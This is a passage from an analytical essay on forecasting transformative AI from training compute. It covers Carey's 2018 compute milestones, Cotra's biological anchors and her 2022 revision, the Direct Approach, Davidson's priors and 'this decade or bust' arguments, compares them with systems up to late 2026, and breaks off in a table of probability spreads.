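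The main reply is that low returns at small scales would matter less if compute passed the brain's level before growth stopped. In the post's comparison, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, had about as much compute as a blackbird's brain would use over 18 years, so systems with as much compute as a human brain might be much more impressive. One commenter argued that if AlphaZero did have a blackbird's compute, its algorithms must be far worse than a blackbird's, because blackbirds cope with the real world and learn without millions of practice games.

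Another commenter asked whether the post's author would accept Garfinkel's argument if there were a measure of capability at least as trustworthy as compute. The author said yes, provided researchers had already known how far AI was from human level on that measure and how fast it was advancing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which evidence to trust. Learning how much compute the observed progress took should make people who forecast from that progress more pessimistic, while people who forecast from the distance to a brain-sized amount of compute should expect to reach that amount sooner.

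*On AI and Compute* also argues that Carey's median is too high, because it measures the compute needed to simulate a physical brain rather than the useful computation the brain does. The post recommends comparing a part of the brain, such as the retina, with software that does the same job, such as machine vision, and scaling up to the whole brain. Using inventor Ray Kurzweil's figure of 1e16 operations a second, it puts the childhood milestone at roughly 1e25 FLOP. It predicted that a training run would reach this size within five years, even if the trend slowed, and that human-level AI would then depend on better algorithms.

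### How the forecast of an end did

The tenfold trend ended long before any company or government reached Carey's caps. At the old rate, training compute would have grown almost 400-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but it only doubled. By mid-2023, the end of Brockman's five years, the old rate would have produced a run of about 2e28 FLOP. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about a thousandth as much.

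The fast growth ending early is consistent with an upper bound, but it shows that affordability was a poor guide to when growth would slow. Carey wrote nine months after AlphaGo Zero came out, so the fast period was probably over by then, and nobody had come close to spending $20 billion on a training run.

Compute still came close to the first milestone, but took seven years from the date of the essay, twice as long as Carey's trend implied. Training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, while the median estimate for the milestone was 5.7e26. The gap is well within the uncertainty of either number. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, compute grew about 3,100-fold in just under eight years, an average of 2.8x per year.

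Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, based on 246 million H100-hours at about $2 an hour. The estimate is uncertain because xAI's public statements about the run are vague. It is lower than the previous section's $0.9 billion because it implies that the chips averaged more than half their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, rather than 30 percent. Both figures are less than a twentieth of Carey's corporate cap and less than a two-hundredth of the government cap.

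These comparisons make the forecast look slightly worse than it was, because Carey's costs included preliminary experiments. If final runs accounted for about a tenth of xAI's research compute spending, as Epoch AI found for OpenAI, the research program behind Grok 4 would have cost roughly $5 billion to $9 billion, a quarter to a half of the corporate cap. That total would include work unrelated to Grok 4.

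OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and the same split in 2026 would put research at around $25 billion. A lab's yearly research budget can now exceed what Carey thought a company might spend on one experiment, although no known training run has cost nearly that much.

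Carey's assumption about hardware prices held up much better than the compute trend. If AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $3 million, Grok 4's cost about 160 times as much and used 3,100 times the compute, so a dollar bought about 19 times as much compute. This is a tenfold improvement every six years, within Carey's range of 4 to 12 years. It also agrees with the 49 percent yearly gain Epoch AI has measured since 2023, which compounds to tenfold in just under six years.

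The slower growth made the milestone cheaper to reach because hardware had more time to improve. Under Carey's assumptions, reaching it in 3.5 years would have cost between $5 billion and $18 billion, including preliminary experiments.

We can repeat Carey's calculation with recent numbers. If the cost of a final run grows 3.5x per year from $490 million, it reaches $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion in 2030. With compute growing 5x per year, the run that hits the lower cap would take about 6e28 FLOP, more than six times the Go milestone. As in 2018, the calculation allows a few years of affordable growth, enough to reach a plausible milestone. However, the original trend broke almost immediately for reasons other than money.

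### What arrived at the childhood milestone

The dates at which training runs reached the various milestones depend heavily on the choice of brain estimate.

| Milestone | Operations per second assumed for the brain | Training compute | Run that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood, lowest estimate | 3e13 | 2e22 FLOP | AlphaGo Zero (2017) or earlier |
| Childhood, 2019 post | 1e16 | 6e24 FLOP, which the post rounds to 1e25 | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
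| 300 years of Go, 2019 post | 1e16 | 9e25 FLOP | Grok-3 (February 2025) |
| Childhood, median estimate | 1e18 | 6e26 FLOP | Grok 4 came close (July 2025); GPT-6 Astra probably passed it (September 2026) |
| 300 years of Go, median estimate | 1e18 | 9e27 FLOP | None known |
| Childhood, highest estimate | 1e25 | 6e33 FLOP | None |
| Evolution of the brain | Not applicable | 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP | None |

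The entry for Astra relies on *New York Times* figures. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: AI Loops 101* that the newspaper put the model's training at nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations. This falls within the previous section's range of 6e26 to 3e27 FLOP.

The 2019 post was fairly accurate on timing. It predicted that a training run of 1e25 FLOP was five years away, and GPT-4 passed that level in four. It was less accurate in predicting that companies would be unable to make training runs larger after about late 2021 and would then depend mainly on new algorithms. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4.

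Systems trained with roughly this much compute are more capable than an 18-year-old in some respects. Very few 18-year-olds contribute to mathematical research, but Epoch AI found that 25 percent of mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and that 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

These abilities did not appear suddenly at 6e26 FLOP. Transformer reported that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, even though Opus 4 took less than a third as much compute as Grok 4 by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Developers can reach similar results with quite different amounts of compute, so no single compute threshold marks where a particular ability appears.

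Developers also did not meet the conditions that Carey attached to the childhood milestone. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in 18 years, so they have not matched a person's efficiency with data. Their strengths also differ from a teenager's, and they are superhuman at some tasks. Developers got the compute but not the brain-like learning algorithm, so Carey's claim about what would happen with an equally efficient algorithm remains untested.

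No economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed so far. This is only modest evidence against treating the median childhood milestone as the compute requirement for transformative AI, because Grok 4 is less than a year and a half old, Astra is about three months old, and new technology can take years to spread. Carey also left open that AGI might need more compute than the Go milestone. The essay's rough check was correct in that nobody had built a transformative system six years after 2018. Multiplying AlphaGo Zero's training compute by the factor that separates it from AlexNet's would give about 5e28 FLOP, some 50 times the estimate for Astra.

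Garfinkel's pessimism about AI progress proved less accurate. Compute growth slowed even sooner than he expected, but progress was not disappointing. The 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero took AI from labeling photographs to mastering a board game. The next increase, of only about 3,000-fold, led to general-purpose systems that write software and assist with mathematical research. Most people would say the smaller increase achieved more. The comparison doesn't isolate the returns to compute, because algorithms also improved and developers turned from games to text, which covers almost every subject. Still, projecting the low returns of 2012 to 2017 forward would have greatly underestimated later progress.

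If compute grows 5x per year from Grok 4, the largest run will reach the Go milestone of 9e27 FLOP in spring 2027. If it grows at that rate from 1e27 FLOP for Astra, the largest run will reach the milestone in early 2028, or in late 2028 at the slower average rate since AlphaGo Zero.

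## How much compute a transformative system might need

Carey's milestones ranged from the compute used by a brain over one childhood to that used over the brain's whole evolution, which is about fifteen orders of magnitude higher. Carey didn't estimate how likely each was to be closest to the truth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra weighted several comparisons with biology and combined them into one distribution. She released the result as *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". Even so, later forecasters have mostly built on it or argued with it.

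### Six comparisons with biology

Cotra estimated how much compute would be needed to train, with 2020 algorithms, a model that would be transformative once many copies were running. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much compute went into "training" it. Epoch AI explains that this question has several reasonable answers.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does from birth to age 32 and assumes machines could learn about as efficiently as people. Cotra doubted this assumption because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The unadjusted estimate also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, would produce a transformative system, but AlphaStar was not transformative. Cotra settled on a median of about 1e28 FLOP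 and gave the anchor little weight.

Most of the weight went to three neural network anchors. For these, Cotra asked what it would take to train a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. The calculation has three factors:

training compute = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person handles in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. Cotra took the operations per subjective second from estimates of the brain's computing power. To get the number of data points, she assumed the network would have the same ratio of parameters (adjustable numbers) to computing power as existing networks. She then used scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs, to estimate how much data a network of that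 size needs.

The remaining factor is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This might be a single sentence if the task is to answer a true-or-false question about that sentence, or months of work if the task is to manage a long research project. Cotra had no direct measurements, so she used three bands: 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (up to 17 minutes), 1,000 to 1 million (up to 12 days) and 1 million to 1 billion (up to 32 years).

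The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing power but gives the network only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Training would then resemble evolution, though with a much more efficient search. Evolution gets feedback on a genome only over a whole life, so Cotra paired this anchor with a horizon of years. The evolution anchor counts all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time and that, on average, each computed as much as a nematode worm.

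| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 1e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e37 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| All of the anchors are too low | None given | 10% |

Cotra turned these requirements into dates by projecting how much compute a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. This gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

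### How far better algorithms have lowered the requirement

Each of these medians is for a system trained with 2020 algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The best 2019 model matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute, a halving every 16 months.

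Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than the image test had shown. Researchers could optimize directly for that test, but they can't do the same for a transformative task until someone has trained a model that performs one. Such a task might also require progress on several problems, such as vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but Cotra acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

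The model's largest error was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten cites a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data to check the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023. Algorithmic efficiency had grown about 3x per year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3x. Effective compute had grown 10.7x per year instead of 3.6x, a gap that compounds to almost three orders of magnitude in six years. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

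Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of task. Measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains, and a hard one. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. The blogger nostalgebraist had already pointed out how little evidence supported the algorithmic forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had already objected that Cotra used single values for such quantities instead of ranges, and he expected faster progress.

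Which anchors developers have already passed depends on the assumed rate of progress. If the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, it falls by a factor of 5.6 between mid-2020 and September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. With progress of 3x per year, it falls by a factor of about 900. The table applies both rates to Cotra's medians and compares the results with the estimate of 1e27 FLOP for Astra. It includes the GPT-N anchor, which Cotra added in 2022.

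| Anchor | Median with 2026 algorithms, at Cotra's rate | Median with 2026 algorithms, at 3x per year | Position of a 1e27 run, at 3x per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2e27 | 1e25 | Passed |
| GPT-N | 5e29 | 3e27 | Half an order of magnitude short |
| Short horizon | 2e31 | 1e29 | 2 orders short |
| Genome | 2e32 | 1e30 | 3 orders short |
| Medium horizon | 5e33 | 3e31 | 4.5 orders short |
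| Long horizon | 2e36 | 1e34 | 7 orders short |
| Evolution | 2e40 | 1e38 | 11 orders short |

At 3x per year, the largest runs passed the lifetime median between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and Grok-3 in February 2025. Another three orders of magnitude would take them past the GPT-N and short-horizon medians and roughly to the genome median. At Cotra's rate, they have not passed any median, and only the lifetime and GPT-N medians are within three orders of magnitude. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7x per year, each order of magnitude takes about a year, so the last column also gives a rough number of years.

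The 3x rate is itself very uncertain. Researchers measured it on language models, and improvements that help a model predict text may help less with the hardest parts of scientific work, which was Cotra's original worry. Some algorithmic gains may also appear only at large scale. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), her follow-up to the report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability that it arrives by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. Several of her reasons concern how much compute such a system would need.

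The most important change was that Cotra lowered the bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. A model that made AI research ten times faster could cut the remaining work on an AI scientist from ten years to one. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so this model could be smaller. AI research also consists largely of writing code and running experiments that give quick feedback, so training could use shorter horizons.

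Cotra had also thought that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that teaching it this ability would require long-horizon training. She still saw little sign that anyone could teach a model this ability without a lot of compute. But she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it, because models trained inefficiently on huge amounts of code might speed up AI research.

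These changes led to the GPT-N anchor, the compute needed to scale an ordinary language model to roughly the size of a brain. The short-horizon anchor assumes an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds, while predicting the next word has a horizon of about one second, so dividing the short-horizon median by 32 gives about 3e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra expected developers to refine such a model with further training, but thought this would take far less data than the original run.

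Cotra's other changes affected her forecast dates more than her estimate of the compute required. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by almost a factor of ten. She also came to expect that profitable AI products would attract more research spending, and that AI would speed up some of the research.

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study gave a reason to expect higher compute needs. Cotra had estimated that the data needed to train a model grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but the study found that data should grow in proportion to parameters. A network of fixed, brain-like size would therefore need more data and more compute. However, the study also showed how to reach a given level of performance with less compute, which would normally mean capable systems could be built sooner. Its findings lengthen the forecast only if the network has to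 be as large as a brain. Commenters on Cotra's update doubted that it does, because an animal cannot easily get more data than a lifetime provides, and evolution may have compensated with a larger brain than an AI developer would need.

### An estimate from text instead of brains

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to estimate the compute needed without comparisons to the brain. They objected that Cotra's distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and that her model yields no testable predictions about intermediate abilities. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, starts from how well a language model predicts text.

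A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The Chinchilla study fitted this formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as developers use larger models and more data. Their sum is the remaining gap between the model's predictions and the real distribution of human text.

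The gap also determines how hard it is to tell the model's writing from a person's. Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time, starts out undecided, and stops on reaching 90 percent confidence. A perfect judge would need, on average, about 1.8 divided by the gap tokens. Human judges miss many of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a slowdown factor. They reason that if an expert could read a whole scientific paper by the model without being able to tell that a person didn't write it, the model must be about as competent as the people who write such papers, since any lack of competence would give it away.

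For example, in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a typical paper has about 5,600 tokens and the median guess for the slowdown is 53. A perfect judge would then need about 106 tokens (5,600 / 53), which corresponds to a gap of 0.017. The formula gives this gap at about 9e30 FLOP if a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data.

The answer depends heavily on the length of the text. Epoch AI's range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. The midpoint is less than four times the length of a typical paper, but the same calculation gives 5e34 FLOP, more than 5,000 times the compute for a typical paper. Loss falls so slowly with compute that doubling the required length raises the compute requirement about 90-fold. The required length is therefore a free parameter in the Direct Approach, much like Cotra's horizon length.

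Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because imitating people perfectly is harder than matching their competence. A Go program can beat every human player while making moves that no human would make. Developers might likewise automate research with much less compute than it would take to copy researchers' every habit. To turn the bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI shrank its distance above 1e25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by two-sevenths, which reduces 5e34 to about 1e32 FLOP. The 2023 post *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* also gives a central estimate of about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

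The bound is loose and could even be too low. The formula has to hold over many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested, and it describes internet text, not science. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post that introduced the approach, suggested that labs had probably already trained on every scientific paper they could get. If so, more data might keep lowering the loss without making a model better at science. The post says the method will most likely prove useless for forecasting, but that existing models are probably worse.

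Still, the two methods agree more closely than their different starting points would suggest. Three and a half years of algorithmic progress at 3x per year lower Epoch AI's figure from 1e32 FLOP to about 2e30 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, which is between Cotra's genome and medium-horizon medians. This agreement only modestly supports either method, because both rely on scaling laws for language models and on guesses about how long a task must be.

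### Brains, horizons and missing ingredients

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, rejected the whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant, much as engineers could build airplanes in 1920 but not in 1900. Brains and chips also use their operations very differently. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that much of what a brain can do depends on how evolution and learning have wired it, which a count of signals between neurons leaves out, while a chip is generic hardware that gets its abilities from software.

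Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, defended a more modest use of the anchors, as a rough guide to when to start taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously and when to be surprised that it hasn't arrived. He argued that even if none of the anchors is accurate, AI models will probably reach a size comparable to the human brain for the first time within a decade or so, and that developers could probably afford even the extreme requirements at the top of Cotra's range within this century.

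However, the evolution anchor, at the top of the range, can't serve as a firm upper bound because it counts only the computation in nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report*, a forum post, points out that evolution also needed a world for animals to live in. Text and simple video games need few computing resources to store or simulate, but a world rich enough to evolve intelligence could need far more.

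Yudkowsky's objection about brains is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the anchors are too high or too low. The objection about new approaches has held up less well, since progress has continued without a change of paradigm. Astral Codex Ten does credit Yudkowsky with expecting transformative AI sooner than Cotra did.

The horizon length has a weaker defense. Cotra herself named it as the largest source of uncertainty, and its range spans nine orders of magnitude without any measurements to support it. Astral Codex Ten replies that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. A model that keeps only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same dates as the full one. The forecast is therefore stable, but its central guess is no better supported.

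Astral Codex Ten also argues that current models rule out the horizon of seconds, because they can already do tasks that take people seconds and yet are not AGI. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which measures how much data a training process needs before it gets useful feedback, with a time horizon, which measures how long a task the finished model can do. A model trained mostly to predict the next word can complete tasks that take people many hours, so training with short feedback evidently can produce long-horizon abilities. This is evidence for the lower-compute anchors. Nobody has tested the short-horizon anchor yet, because at 3x progress the largest runs are still two orders of magnitude short of its median.

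Other critics think compute is the wrong thing to measure. Another Astral Codex Ten reader asked what training data could make a brain-sized network think like a person, and doubted that trial and error would find out if each attempt cost $100 billion. In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, the reviewer replies that Cotra's framework can represent this view. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can put more probability on very high compute requirements, and assume those requirements fall as fast as data collection improves. This works, but the reviewer concedes that it makes the model harder to use and its output less interesting. If AI lacks something that compute can't replace, we can infer little about when transformative AI will arrive from compute growing by more orders of magnitude.

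Developers train newer models first on text prediction and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from whether it succeeded. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculated that reinforcement learning yields between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than text prediction. Text prediction gives feedback on every token, while a long attempt at a math problem may only be marked right or wrong at the end. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared published results and found that matching the gain from 100 times more computation while answering takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

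Ord's argument essentially applies Cotra's worry about long horizons to a method that developers already use. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total compute because it made up a tiny share of training. Once it makes up half, a further tenfold increase multiplies the compute for the whole run by more than five. If the remaining gains have to come from reinforcement learning, a transformative system could need several orders of magnitude more compute than the GPT-N anchor suggests.

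Progress has not slowed since Ord wrote, so low efficiency in one stage of training has not so far limited progress overall. This doesn't refute the calculation, because developers have also improved their algorithms and let models compute for longer while answering.

### The estimates against the systems of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. It also found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat, on coding and optimization tasks, the skilled people it tested.

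The results in mathematics are even more striking. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. One pessimistic reader of Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* had named that problem, among others, as a test of how long the necessary breakthroughs in AI might take. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues examined the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), and their committee accepted it. Sophie Huiberts, an optimization researcher, described AI solutions to her field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026).

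Economic growth, by contrast, is nowhere near a transformative rate. Cotra's economic definition of transformative AI, which she discussed on the AXRP podcast in 2021, requires the world economy to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times faster than today. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

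What this implies about the compute requirement depends on how "transformative" is defined. One ability-based definition, Karnofsky's, requires a system to be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a transformative technology. The 2026 systems meet part of that standard. They can do some of the hardest intellectual work, but mainly where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Running experiments, choosing research directions and handling months of loosely defined work are harder to train for and to test. METR's 27-hour figure is also for tasks that models complete only half the time, which is well short of doing a job unaided.

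Cotra's lower bar, automating AI research, looks closer. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated that AI had made their coding 4x faster, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Employees probably overestimate the gain, according to the update, which associates full automation of coding with a speedup of about 20x. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 percent, about double its author's previous estimate.

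On an ability-based definition, the requirement with current algorithms is probably above 1e27 FLOP, but the evidence favors the lower anchors. If the long-horizon median of 1e34 were right, today's models would have a ten-millionth of the necessary compute, and it would be surprising that they can already prove famous conjectures and do day-long programming tasks. This is still possible, because the last few abilities might need far more compute than the others. OpenAI may also have used unreleased models for some of the proofs, and those could have taken more compute than Astra.

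Slow productivity growth is only weak evidence that a transformative system needs more compute. It is compatible with almost all of Cotra's distribution, including the low end, because companies need years to reorganize around a new technology. Only models that have been available for several years, such as GPT-4, offer a fair test. GPT-4 was trained with 2e25 FLOP. Adjusted for three years of algorithmic progress at 3x per year, that equals about 5e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly a twentieth of even the lifetime median. The first models past that median are less than two years old.

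Meeting an economic definition may still take more compute. To raise growth to 20 percent a year, AI would have to take over most of the work in the economy, including work that is hard to check and work that requires robots. A model that could automate AI research but not the work of a hospital or a building site would meet Cotra's revised bar before it changed national statistics. That model might also help build the systems that do the remaining work, so the economic bar could be met soon after Cotra's even if it requires far more compute.

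Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. If algorithms improve 3x per year until then, such a run would be equivalent to about 7e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That would exceed the short-horizon and genome medians and Epoch AI's adjusted central estimate from the Direct Approach, but it would be a factor of four or five below the medium-horizon median, the anchor Cotra weighted most heavily. At Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress, the same run would be equivalent to about 3e30 FLOP, which would exceed the lifetime median and roughly match the GPT-N median but be well below the rest.

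## From compute crossed to a probability

Cotra's median requirements range from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. With that much uncertainty, a forecaster can't compare next year's largest run with a single target. Instead, the forecaster has to spread probability over the possible values of the compute requirement and add up the share that developers reach during the year:

chance of success in a year = orders of magnitude crossed that year × probability per order of magnitude

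The first factor depends on how fast training compute grows, and the second on beliefs about how much compute is required. If each order of magnitude has roughly the same probability, the yearly chance rises and falls with the growth rate. Several forecasters have concluded from this that a transformative system will come either during the current scale-up or much later.

### Ten orders of magnitude, spread evenly

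Suppose the training compute required for transformative AI is equally likely to fall in any of the ten orders of magnitude above 5e26 FLOP, the approximate size of the Grok 4 run. Each order of magnitude then has a 10% chance of containing the requirement. If compute grows 5x per year, developers cross 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which adds about 7 percentage points to the probability that they have reached the requirement. At 1.3x, they cross 0.11 orders a year, which adds about 1.1 points.

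If training compute grows from 5e26 to 2e29 FLOP in 3.7 years, it covers 2.6 orders of magnitude and adds 26 percentage points to the probability that a transformative system has arrived. If compute then grows only 1.3x per year, the next 2.6 orders add another 26 points but take about 23 years. A transformative system is therefore as likely to arrive in those 23 years as in the first 3.7.

That factor of six comes from the two growth rates alone. If the even spread covers twenty orders of magnitude instead of ten, each order is worth 5 percentage points and each of the two periods adds 13. The yearly chance still falls to a sixth when growth slows. We can therefore infer much more from an even spread about how the yearly chance will change than about how high it is. Even over ten orders, there is a 74 percent chance that the fast run ends without success, and the cumulative chance doesn't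 reach 50 percent until 21 years after the fast run ends.

### Davidson's version

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson asks what probability someone should give to AGI by 2036 if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Since then, this person has received only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

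Davidson treats the history of AI research as a series of failed trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The traditional formula for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next trial succeeds after N failures at 1/(N + 2). But Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that if the founders of the field had applied this rule, they would have expected AGI within one year with 50 percent probability, and within ten years with 91 percent.

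Davidson therefore chose a much lower chance for the first trial, based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. If a trial is one calendar year, the central value is 1/300, and after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n). By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1/364. The chance of success within the next 16 years was about 4 percent.

A trial can also be defined as a 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest training run. Each tenfold increase, such as from 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP or from 1e26 to 1e27, then contains about 231 trials. Compute was growing so fast that many trials would take place by 2036, which raised the central estimate to 15 percent. The estimate was 8 percent when trials were based on the total years of work by AI researchers.

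The 15 percent is an average of four methods, one of which spreads probability evenly, like the example above. The spread runs from 1e21 FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized model for two weeks while developers fix its bugs, to 1e41 FLOP, the compute of evolution. Davidson reserved 20 percent for requirements above 1e41, which leaves 4 percentage points for each of the twenty orders of magnitude in the range. This method gave 15 percent by 2036 if the largest training run at that point cost $100 million, and 29 percent if it cost $100 billion.

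The cheaper scenario is already out of date. If prices fell a hundredfold, as Davidson assumed, a $100 million run in 2036 would use about 7e26 FLOP. The largest runs have already reached roughly that size, so nearly all the trials due by 2036 in this scenario took place a decade early, without producing AGI in Davidson's sense. If we continue the same even spread from 5e26 FLOP, a run to 2e29 has about a 13 percent chance of success. That is half the figure in the worked example, mainly because Davidson's range extends much higher.

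### "This decade or bust"

Carl Shulman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, used the even spread to argue about timing in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said training compute had grown by more than twenty orders of magnitude since 1952, almost half of them since 2010. Developers were therefore passing possible compute requirements for AI about four times as fast as before, so he argued that the chance of AI arriving in any given year was unusually high during this period.

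Shulman set the limits of the range by comparison with biology. For the lower limit, Shulman thought a general intelligence was very unlikely to need less compute than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute. For the upper limit, developers should be able to use less compute than evolution did, because evolution keeps producing the same fatal mutations and passes on only a small amount of DNA to each generation. In the 2000s, Shulman would have put similar weight on 1e25, 1e30 and 1e35 operations, with less on the next few years because nothing then looked close to AGI. By 2023, Shulman expected the scale-up to cover about half of the remaining range in roughly ten years, and so placed about half of the probability in that period, provided that people ever build AI of this kind.

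The share of the range that the scale-up covers depends on the top of the range and on how long the growth lasts. If the top is 1e41 FLOP, it is almost sixteen orders of magnitude above GPT-4. Ten years of 5x annual growth would cover seven of them, a little under half. Growth to a run of 2e29 FLOP would cover only four, about a quarter. Covering half would require fast growth to continue into the 2030s, or a lower top.

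In the 80,000 Hours guide he wrote in 2025, Benjamin Todd added the research workforce to the argument. He expects the most important advances to come while compute and the number of researchers are both growing fastest. In the guide, he considers it about equally likely that either AI that can speed up AI research arrives by about 2028 to 2032 or progress slows. His own probability for the first outcome varies between 30 and 80 percent "depending on the day".

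An even spread gives a run to 2e29 FLOP a 50 percent probability only if the range is about five orders of magnitude wide, which would rule out any requirement above roughly 1e32 FLOP. Todd's estimate is easier to defend in effective compute. If algorithms improve 3x per year during the fast run, effective compute grows by 4.4 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 44 percentage points on the ten-order spread. Todd's threshold is also lower than Davidson's, because an AI could speed up AI research without being able to do everything else.

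Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculated how long "much later" might be. Nesov expects the compute of frontier models to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If growth then comes only from price-performance, which Nesov expects to improve 1.4x per year, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. So if AI hasn't reached certain crucial capabilities by around 2030, reaching them could take decades. One commenter expects chip production to keep expanding too, which would bring total growth to 1.56x per year. In the worked example, Nesov's rate would shorten the slow period from 23 years to 18, and the commenter's to less than 14.

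Patel (2025) later reached a similar conclusion in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, despite being skeptical of very early dates. Patel summed it up as "this decade or bust", then explained that "bust" just meant a lower probability per year. Patel thinks that after 2030 progress has to come mostly from better algorithms, and that researchers will already have found the easier improvements.

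### Other spreads, and what failure would show

The table compares the even spread with four others, all starting at 5e26 FLOP. In the third row, the probability per order of magnitude rises steadily to a peak five orders above the start, then falls at the same rate. In the fourth, it is highest at the start and falls steadily to zero.

| Spread of the compute requirement | Fast run to 2e29 (3.7 years) | Next 2.6 orders at 1.3x per year (23 years) | Higher, or never |
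|---|---|---|---|
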